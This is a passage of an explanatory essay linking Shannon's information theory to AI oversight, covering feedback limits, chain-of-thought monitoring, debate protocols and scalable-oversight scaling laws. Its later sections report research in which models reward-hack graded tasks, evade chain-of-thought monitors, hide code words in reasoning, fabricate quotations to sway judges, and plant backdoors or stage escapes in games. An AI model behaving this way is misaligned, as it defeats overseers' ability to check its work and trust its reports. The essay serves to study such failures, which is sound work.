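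Both of the main third-generation mobile phone standards, UMTS and CDMA2000, used turbo codes, sending between two and four digits for every digit of data. By 2006 Gallager's codes were in standards for satellite television and fast Ethernet.

### A proof that a practical code reaches capacity

Engineers could now get very close to capacity, but they knew this mostly from simulations. Proofs that Gallager's codes could get arbitrarily close existed only for channels that erase digits without changing them. Forney had shown in 1966 that nested codes could work at any rate below capacity with a decoding effort that grows only as a power of the block length. Arıkan's *Channel polarization* (2008, published in a journal in 2009) gave a simpler construction that needed much less computation.

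His polar codes are easiest to follow on a line that erases half the digits at random and so has a capacity of 0.5. To send digits U and V, the sender first transmits a 0 if they are equal and a 1 if they differ, then transmits V. The receiver works out U first, which requires both transmissions, and both arrive with probability 1/4. Given U, either transmission is enough to find V, and at least one arrives with probability 3/4. The sender has turned two equally unreliable positions into a worse one and a better one, while their average chance of success is still 1/2.

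Repeating the trick turns the 1/4 into 1/16 and 7/16, and the 3/4 into 9/16 and 15/16. After many rounds, nearly every position has a value close to 0 or 1, and about half have values close to 1. The sender puts data in those positions and fills the rest with digits the receiver already knows, so the rate is close to the capacity of 1/2.

Arıkan proved that this works for any channel with two input symbols that noise affects in the same way. For a block of N digits, encoding and decoding take work proportional to N log N, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the work. But the proven bound on decoding failures shrinks only as the fourth root of the block length, so cutting it to a tenth requires blocks 10,000 times as long. Arıkan also knew of no efficient way to calculate exactly how good each position is, except for channels that erase digits.

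### "The Bandwagon"

The theory had become famous long before it had much effect on telephone lines. In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine compared it to relativity and quantum theory. Shannon had read a draft and asked the writer to tone down the comparison, without success, according to *TMI*, another chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography. Researchers in other fields were soon using the theory. One paper proposed applying it to birdsong, since birds also have to communicate through noise. In 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' group on information theory asked whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

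Shannon replied in 1956 with a short editorial called "The Bandwagon". He wrote that the theory had "certainly been sold, if not oversold". He described its core as a branch of mathematics that was aimed at a particular kind of problem and might have little to do with psychology or economics. He expected many of its ideas to prove useful in other fields, but researchers would have to establish this through "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", not by translating words from one subject to another. He also told his own colleagues to publish fewer and better papers.

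Telephone engineers already had a law of noise to use in Shannon's formula. But a biologist who wants to know how much information a bird's song conveys has to find out which songs the bird might have sung, how often it sings each one, and which differences other birds notice. The biologist can easily guess these things and calculate an entropy in bits, but the result is only as accurate as the guesses.

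## Can human oversight of AI be treated as a noisy channel?

People who judge AI outputs make mistakes, much as telephone lines introduce errors into a signal, so it is natural to try applying Shannon's formulas to their judgments. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to find out what kind of errors the judges make.

### Counting the judgements

As an illustration, suppose a developer wants an AI system to adopt the right one of a million candidate behaviours, all equally likely to be right. A judge compares two outputs at a time and picks the better one, but errs at random in a quarter of the comparisons. This is Shannon's line that flips digits, with an error rate of 25% instead of 10%, so each comparison carries at most

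1 − (0.25 × log₂ 4 + 0.75 × log₂(4/3)) = 0.189 bits.

Singling out one candidate in a million takes log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits, so the developer needs at least 106 comparisons.

The reason is a result known as Fano's inequality, after Robert Fano. Suppose a learner studies the judge's answers and names a behaviour, and that the name is wrong with probability e. A helper who knows the truth could then correct the learner. The helper needs at most 1 bit to tell the learner whether the guess was right and, when it was wrong, at most log₂ M bits to identify the right one of the M candidates. The learner's remaining uncertainty is therefore no more than 1 + e log₂ M. It is also equal to log₂ M minus I, the information in the judge's answers, which gives

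e ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

Fifty comparisons provide at most 9.4 bits, so a learner that stops there will be wrong at least 48% of the time, whatever its method.

Getting down to 106 comparisons would require a very good code. A simpler plan is to find 20 questions that each split the candidates in half, ask each question 37 times, and take the majority answer. This gets all 20 right about 99% of the time, but it needs 740 comparisons.

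Even 740 comparisons is a small number, since developers routinely collect many thousands. The number needed also grows slowly as candidates are added, so a trillion candidates need only twice as many comparisons as a million. If real judges were like the one in this illustration, developers could teach a system almost anything people wanted in an afternoon, but they can't, which is a good reason to doubt the illustration.

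A bare verdict carries little information, which is part of the difficulty. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit, and that two pieces of reasoning with very different mistakes can get the same score. It proposes written feedback on each step instead. But more detailed feedback doesn't help much if the judge makes systematic errors.

### Mistakes that more judgements don't remove

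Suppose the judges always get the same quarter of the comparisons wrong, perhaps because they prefer a confident answer whenever they can't check the facts. A hundred more judges with the same habit would repeat the same mistakes, so the majority vote would seem more certain but be no more accurate.

In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate the loss such a bias causes. Gaikwad considers a set of hard cases and two possible worlds in which opposite answers to those cases are right. In one world judges pick the better answer slightly more than half the time, and in the other slightly less. Gaikwad derives a minimum loss that shrinks exponentially as the number of judgements grows, and argues that someone who could flag the hard cases would need far fewer judgements.

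The set-up contains a mistake. Suppose answer A is right in one world, where judges pick the better answer 60% of the time, and answer B is right in the other, where they pick the better answer 40% of the time. Judges then pick A 60% of the time in both worlds, so no number of judgments can reveal which world it is, even if somebody flags every hard case. Gaikwad's proof requires the judges' choices to differ between the two worlds. The set-up as written supports a more pessimistic conclusion than the theorem does, namely that the developer has to learn from some other source whether judges tend to pick the better answer or the worse one.

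Combining several sources of feedback can help if their biases differ, but the learner has to account for them. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a standard method can do worse than necessary if it treats every source as ideal.

Unlike thermal noise, which doesn't depend on the sender's aims, a judge's error rate also depends on which outputs the AI system produces, and training favours outputs that win comparisons. A judge who is right 75% of the time before training may be right much less often afterwards, because the system now produces more outputs that fool the judge. This is closer to Shannon's problem of a codebreaker who adapts to the cipher than to his problem of a noisy telephone line.

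*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) treats oversight as a game in which the AI system knows something about the situation and the human knows what she wants. The system chooses whether to act or ask, and she can correct it only if it asks. She learns something from a request only if the system asks more often in some situations than in others, so the amount of information in the same request depends on the system's strategy.

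Information theorists rely heavily on the data-processing inequality, by which no later stage of a one-way chain can add information about where the chain began. The inequality need not hold when influence runs both ways. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a simple case in which there is no such chain. Suppose events happen by pure chance, and a person's only action is to report whether the first one matched her goal. Her report has no effect on the event, but anyone who sees both can learn about her goal. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish reacting to events from causing them. The paper instead uses directed information, which counts only what actions reveal about later events.

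A judge can transmit a bad preference perfectly, and the learner would then identify a bad behaviour. According to *TMI*, Fano disliked the name "information theory" because the theory is about the transmission of information, not information itself. Even if none of the million candidates in the illustration were good, the learner would still need 19.9 bits to pick one out.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a reward that mixes true quality with something irrelevant. In its model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Suppose that 60% of a system's answers are good and get a reward of 0.5, 39% are bad and get 0, and 1% are flattering but wrong and get 1. The reward looks reliable because it nearly always ranks good answers above the others. With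 λ = 0.2, training raises the share of good answers to 80%. With λ = 0.1, it lowers the share to 29%, and most answers are flattering but wrong.

### What a controller needs to know

Oversight includes correction as well as judgement. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety, which limits how much an operator can correct with a given number of responses. Suppose a machine can go wrong in 64 ways and its operator has 8 possible responses. If different faults lead to different results whenever the operator gives the same response, the operator can't reduce the number of possible results below 64 ÷ 8 = 8. In bits, the variety of the faults is 6, and the responses can remove at most 3, leaving at least 3.

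In *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, Krippendorff treats this as another form of Shannon's theorem about the second channel an observer needs to correct errors in a noisy channel.

An off switch doesn't satisfy the condition in Ashby's law, because switching an AI system off gives the same result whatever the fault was. An overseer who is willing to use the switch every time needs no variety of responses and no information. The overseer does need information if people want the system to keep doing useful work.

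Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, include both possibilities in one bound. They measure the disorder of a system by its entropy and ask how much a controller can reduce it. Their theorem is

ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I(X; C),

where X is the state of the system and C the state of the controller after observing it. Each bit that the controller gathers can remove at most one extra bit of disorder.

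Their example is a system with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can leave the state alone or flip it. A controller that acts without seeing the state leaves it as uncertain as before. A controller that sees the state can always produce a 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy. With a sensor as unreliable as the judge in the illustration, the controller gets a 0 three times in four. The remaining entropy is 0.811 bits, so the controller has removed 0.189 bits, which is exactly the amount of information it gathered.

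Touchette and Lloyd also consider chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. If the range of possible states doubles at each step, the controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step just to stop the range from widening. A similar limit may apply to an AI agent that makes thousands of choices between reviews. If the overseer can't observe enough of those choices, the only way to keep the agent's behaviour within a narrow range is to restrict what it can do.

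But a narrow range isn't necessarily a good one. A coding agent that always alters the tests has zero entropy. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares the theory to that of a memoryless channel and leaves for future work controllers that remember, learn and adapt, as AI systems and their overseers do.

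Engineers have found this approach more useful when they can measure both a system's state and their own success. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a related theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall. AI overseers have no measure of success equivalent to drag.

### Recent theorems about feedback

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) is the most direct application of Shannon's theory to human feedback. Cao treats a person as two channels in a row. What the person truly wants, U, becomes a limited internal judgement, H, which the person expresses as feedback, Y. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't contain more information about U than the narrower channel can carry. Cao calls this limit the total capacity, C.

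The theorem then follows from Fano's inequality. Suppose there are M possible targets that differ enough for no action to suit two of them. If all are equally likely, the average loss is at least

(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

with C in bits. Here ε is the largest loss when the system has the right target, and Δ is the minimum extra loss when it has a wrong one. If a correct choice costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, a million targets and a capacity of 10 bits give a loss of at least 45%.

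Cao concludes that collecting more labels can't overcome this limit, but this follows from the set-up, in which the system receives one feedback signal about each target. If that signal consists of 53 of the noisy comparisons in the illustration, C is 10 bits. With 106 comparisons, C is 20 bits and the limit disappears. Asking more questions wouldn't help if the person's internal judgement were a poor summary of what they want, because the answers could reveal only that summary. This may well be true of people, but a theorem can't establish it.

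Cao also gives an upper limit on loss that depends on the same capacity, and suggests that once a system has absorbed the useful part of the feedback, further training fits it to the judges' quirks. Models' tendency to flatter their users is consistent with this, but also with simpler explanations, including the irrelevant component of the reward described above.

Calculating Cao's bound for a real system would require measuring C and counting the targets. The same difficulty arises in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), which models a human and a much more capable AI system. Its formula for the communication they need depends on how many distinctions each can make. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows these numbers for large language models, so the formula predicts the form of the relationship but no usable figure. The paper's estimate of about 1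 to 2 bits per comparison is at least five times the figure in the illustration, and a choice between two outputs can carry at most 1 bit.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a useful standard for such results. It divides Shannon's achievement into a limit that engineers can compute from the channel's properties, a penalty for exceeding it, and codes that work below it. Cao has a formula for the penalty, but nobody can yet compute the limit for a human judge, and the theorem doesn't provide a better way to collect feedback. *The Deterministic Horizon* also claims that every later result of its kind in computer science follows Shannon's pattern, which is the sort of overselling Shannon complained about in "The Bandwagon".

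*Interaction Scaling* (2026) makes a more modest claim that developers can use. When a model reviews its own draft without outside evidence, the review can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model and the prompt already did. Running a program, measuring a page layout or looking something up can add information. The paper notes that this limits information, not quality, and uses a separate measurement to show that gains from unaided review level off.

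Having information is different from being able to use it, as Diffie and Hellman's eavesdropper shows. Checking a draft, like calculating, can be worthwhile because it helps us use information we already have.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer, usually another model, can read it for signs of cheating. Shannon's measure can badly overstate what this overseer learns, because an encrypted text can keep all its information even when the overseer can't read it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures usable information, which is how much better the best reader of a given kind performs a task with the text than without it. A helpful text in French contains no usable information for a reader who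 knows only English.

Researchers compared how much a model gains from its own reasoning with how much a trusted model of similar ability gains from the same reasoning. In one test, they trained a model to use private code words while keeping track of a coin. A model that hadn't been trained on the code words got only 8% as much benefit from the reasoning. Giving an outside reader more time to think narrowed such gaps. Shannon's measure could not show this change because it already assumes unlimited time to think.

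A gap of zero doesn't mean the text is harmless. In another test, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The gap was not positive, because an ordinary model could detect the tone just as well.

A second paper, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, asks how much a chain of thought can help a monitor at all. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y whatever the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Compared with an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt, one that also reads the reasoning can improve its accuracy by at most

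√(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I, in natural units, is the information that the reasoning adds about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If the reasoning adds 0.03 bits, the improvement can't exceed about 20 percentage points.

The reasoning must therefore contain some information about the output, but this isn't sufficient. A chain of thought might reveal a program's variable names but not whether the program cheats. A real monitor can also fall short of the ideal by misreading the reasoning and expecting the wrong output, or by predicting the output correctly but failing to recognise it as cheating. Anwar and colleagues prove that these two errors together set an upper limit on how far a real monitor can fall below the ideal.

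They then trained small models (7 billion parameters) on three tasks that allowed cheating. In a programming task, code could pass two visible tests and fail a hidden one. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and got full marks for anything that compiled, even if it had no relevant content.

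On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat in the answer, even without any reward for fooling a monitor. Adding such a reward made this worse. On the programming task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to evade the monitor and went back to cheating.

As a remedy, Anwar and colleagues tested an extra reward for mutual information between the reasoning and the output. With it, the model stopped cheating on the programming task and never started cheating on the mathematics task. On the Lean task it cheated less but did not stop. Mutual information also tracked the monitor's accuracy poorly on that task, although the two had fallen together on the other tasks when the model was under pressure to fool the monitor. This is a significant weakness because the Lean task most resembles the situations in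 which people need oversight, where there is no easy and reliable way to check the answer.

A system might also learn to game the new reward, for instance by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. When they told it that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of reasoning texts containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. Another model classified only about 1% of the texts as deliberate gaming, and the measured information rose from 0.051 to 0.064, which they don't consider meaningful. The jump in copying is still a reason to repeat the test on frontier systems, with longer training.

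This work comes closer than other recent work on oversight to the hypothesis and experiment that Shannon asked for in "The Bandwagon". The theory identified a quantity, training on that quantity changed what models did, and the Lean task exposed a limit. But the theory covers only properties of the output, so it may not apply to a monitor meant to detect something about the model itself, such as whether the model realises that it is being tested.

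### The Alignment Project

The British government is funding more theory of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, calls for proofs about what AI systems can hide and what overseers can detect. One problem is to find limits on how much a model can conceal in ordinary language. The known methods of concealment with strong cryptographic guarantees usually require longer calculations than a language model performs internally, so it is unclear whether a model could learn these methods in training.

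Another problem is backdoors, which make a system behave differently when it meets a particular trigger. Cryptographers have shown how to build a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, but only in a network with a special mathematical structure. The institute wants to know whether such backdoors can be built in more ordinary networks, and whether further training can remove a backdoor that nobody has found. These questions depend on how much computation an overseer can do, so they are closer to Diffie and Hellman's work than to Shannon's.

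The project began in July 2025 and awarded its first 60 grants in February 2026, from more than 800 applications. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27 million. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, which could help when a system chooses what to tell its judge. The institute had planned another round for the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

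The UK AI Security Institute itself makes the comparison with Shannon in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a different part of its agenda. It says the concept of entropy made information theory far more tractable, and it hopes AI security has intuitive concepts that would do the same for it once made precise. It looks for them in the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

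## Has the study of debate between AIs produced a theory of oversight?

A single judge can convey only a limited amount of information to an AI system, and adding judges with the same bias doesn't help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that the systems under review should help the judge. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

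Researchers have since proved theorems about debate, tested it with people, found a failure that the theorems' assumptions had ruled out, and proved new theorems to address it. They have also begun to train language models through debate.

### One branch of an argument

Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or hotel prices, because a debate follows only one of the dozens of lines of argument that a full comparison would cover. Each debater has a reason to steer the debate towards the other's weakest point.

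To see how much a judge could learn from one branch, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with a program limited to polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test every number.

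Alice has to say how many of her seven primes are in each half of the range. She correctly says that four are from 0 to 7, but falsely claims that three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count, so Alice splits the upper half and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second count again, and she claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. When Bob disputes the last pair, she has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and she picks 15. Alice loses because the judge finds that 15 is divisible by 3.

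This took four rounds, and each doubling of the range adds only one more. A debate about the primes below a billion would take 30 rounds and still end with a test of a single number. Wherever Alice puts her lie, Bob can trace it to a single number, so her best strategy is to give the right count at the start.

A judge who answers questions alone can handle the class P, problems that are quick to solve. A judge who checks someone else's answer can handle NP, and one who also hears an objection to that answer can handle problems one level beyond NP. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, as long as both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time*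 (2026) adds that this judge needs to look at only a tiny part of the debate, whose size grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues called the comparison an analogy, since people are not polynomial-time programs. They could hardly test debate on real arguments because the language models of the time were too weak to debate, as Quanta Magazine notes. In their one experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels.

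### The flaw that neither side could find

In 2020, before language models could debate, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described trials in which people played the debaters and the judge. The questions included physics problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Some of the problems were familiar from ordinary arguments. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so Barnes and Christiano made both sides list explicit claims and then focus on one of them. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so that the copy's answers couldn't depend on how the debate went afterwards. This rule also extended the theorem to NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE.

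Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

They illustrated this with prime factors, and a small number shows how it works. If a number p is prime and greater than 2, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. This test takes at most 24 multiplications, and it doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose Alice insists that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so she divides those numbers into eight groups of eleven and claims that no group contains a factor. All her claims are true except the last, which is false because 8,051 = 83 × 97.

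Bob can find the 83 because the number is small. If it were several hundred digits long, the remainder test would still be quick, but nobody knows a quick way to find the factors. Bob could then be certain that one of Alice's claims is false without being able to say which. If he picked a group at random, he would probably pick a true claim, and Alice would look honest.

Telling the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help Bob, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step anyone checks turns out to be fine. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring trick itself to fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that type. But they found they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and these looked much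 like the honest ones. An honest argument could also reach about 30 steps with less than half of it written out.

To deceive the judge, the debater repeatedly asserts subclaims that would help its case and that each have about an even chance of being true. After enough rounds, the debater has a stock of false but plausible statements to build on.

The PSPACE theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that Bob can always tell which half of the range contains the lie. To do that in the prime-counting debate, he would have to count the primes himself. Irving and others had noticed years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The trials showed that ordinary debaters could exploit this limit almost whenever they wanted. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can essentially trust only what they have the resources to verify.

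### Writing everything down

The first repair was to make debaters write out every step of their arguments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require the honest debater to be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose an argument that a program is correct has a million steps. Alice writes out all of them, Bob reads through them and names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Alice can't hide a mistake that takes huge amounts of computation to find, because she has written out every step and each one is small enough to check.

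The debaters have to do the extra work. A system may reach a conclusion by a short calculation that a person couldn't follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could check may be too long for the system to produce. For such questions the debaters have to go back to exploring one branch at a time, which makes obfuscation possible again.

### Letting Bob be unsure

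The second repair changes what Bob has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask him to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and the debate goes like this:

1. Alice states her answer. Bob states how likely it is that the claim in question is true. Alice earns a small amount, which is larger on average if his estimate favours her answer.
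2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she wins the difference from him on average. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
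5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with higher stakes. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

In the earlier example of the long number, Bob has done the remainder test, so he gives "this number is prime" a probability of zero. Alice divides the possible factors into eight groups and claims of each group that it contains no factor. Bob replies that exactly one of the eight claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 7/8 probability of being true, but the probability that all eight are true is zero. This agrees with Bob's first estimate, so Alice gets no reward in this round.

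Alice now has to choose a group. Suppose, for simplicity, that the truth about this group is revealed immediately. If she bets that Bob's 7/8 is too low, she wins 1/8 in seven cases out of eight and loses 7/8 in the eighth, so she breaks even on average. To do better, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because she can't expect to gain from betting on an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

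Bob's new freedom can also defeat an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct argument of 100 steps, all of them necessary, and Bob says that exactly one is wrong but that he can't tell which. He gives each step a 99% probability of being correct and the whole argument a probability of zero. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, yet whichever step Alice picks, his estimate is off by only one percentage point.

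Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the argument to be stable. In a ρ-stable argument, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. The 100-step chain has a ρ of 100. Their example of a stable argument is a majority of studies in favour of a drug. If 200 of 300 studies find that the drug works, 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to erase the majority. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, so ρ is 4.

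The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels in the debate. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that he can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second part doesn't require stability, so if Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are right.

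These guarantees can require a lot of computation. The computation that the theorem allows Bob grows by more than a factor of eight for each extra subclaim in a round. Developers may also need to run roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. With ten levels, that is about a million debates if ρ is 4, and an infeasible number if ρ is 100.

Like Shannon's proof that good codes exist, this proof doesn't provide a usable example. Its procedure for building Bob's strategy requires the true answers, which nobody would have.

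The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. Barnes, whose trials had raised the problem, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, because the 100-step chain is still out of reach, and many careful arguments are chains. Theorists are still working on new protocols, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

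### Does debate help a judge?

Experiments with language models up to 2024 relied heavily on reading tests. The debaters had read a short story and could quote from it, but the judge saw only the quoted passages. The usual baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate did better, but the comparison was sometimes unfair. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge in one experiment believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and still found that verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

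Some of the benefit probably came from the quotations, since the benefit shrank when the judge could also read the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore let the judge see everything. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

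In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test both conditions before relying on debate. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

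People also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people who weren't experts on the topics, which included supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With a lone adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

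When models became the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Groups of people did best when they combined their answers by weighted voting, which reached 65.3%. Larger groups of models did no better than small ones. In panels of similar models, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

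### Does training on debate work?

The original proposal was to train systems on debate, which puts far more pressure on the judge than a few test questions do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems whose answers they knew but kept out of the training. The judge was a smaller, fixed model. In the baseline, it read each solution and rewarded those it thought correct. In debate, the model being trained also played a critic, which received whatever reward the solver didn't.

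The baseline clearly shows over-optimisation. The solver learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and then largely held, compared with a peak of 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

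But the critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. They think that debate training without such limits leads to hacking the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and wrote in capital letters. A rebuttal from the solver undid much of the damage. In another test, a critic rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth improved only slowly, although a similar critic could learn to recognise the truth. This casts some doubt on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with such a judge.

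Theorists would expect the contest between solver and critic to matter, but the evidence conflicts. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On some tasks, selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the critiques as well made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. This may be because a solver has more time to discover a fixed critic's weaknesses in a long training run than when the best of its 20 attempts is selected.

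Prover-estimator debate has worked less well in practice than in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on it and found that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. The theorem describes the best strategies for both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

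Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability between overseer and system. They set models against each other in four games. One side, the Guard, tries to catch or resist the other, called Houdini. Each model gets a rating for each role, as chess players do, and the Guard's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

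where G and H are the two ratings. A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on a public site where people compare models' answers. In Debate, where the judge is the Guard, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, presumably because the advantages of two equally strong debaters cancel out. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender.

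They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which oversaw a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives the results for the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What Houdini tries to do | Success rate of oversight |
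|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate does much better than the other games, but an overseer that fails half the time gives little protection. The games are also simplified. The debaters answered quiz questions and never colluded against the judge, and Houdini only role-played its escape. These rates are estimates for four games, and better rules might improve on them, whereas Shannon's capacity limits what any method can achieve.

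### The resemblance to Shannon's path

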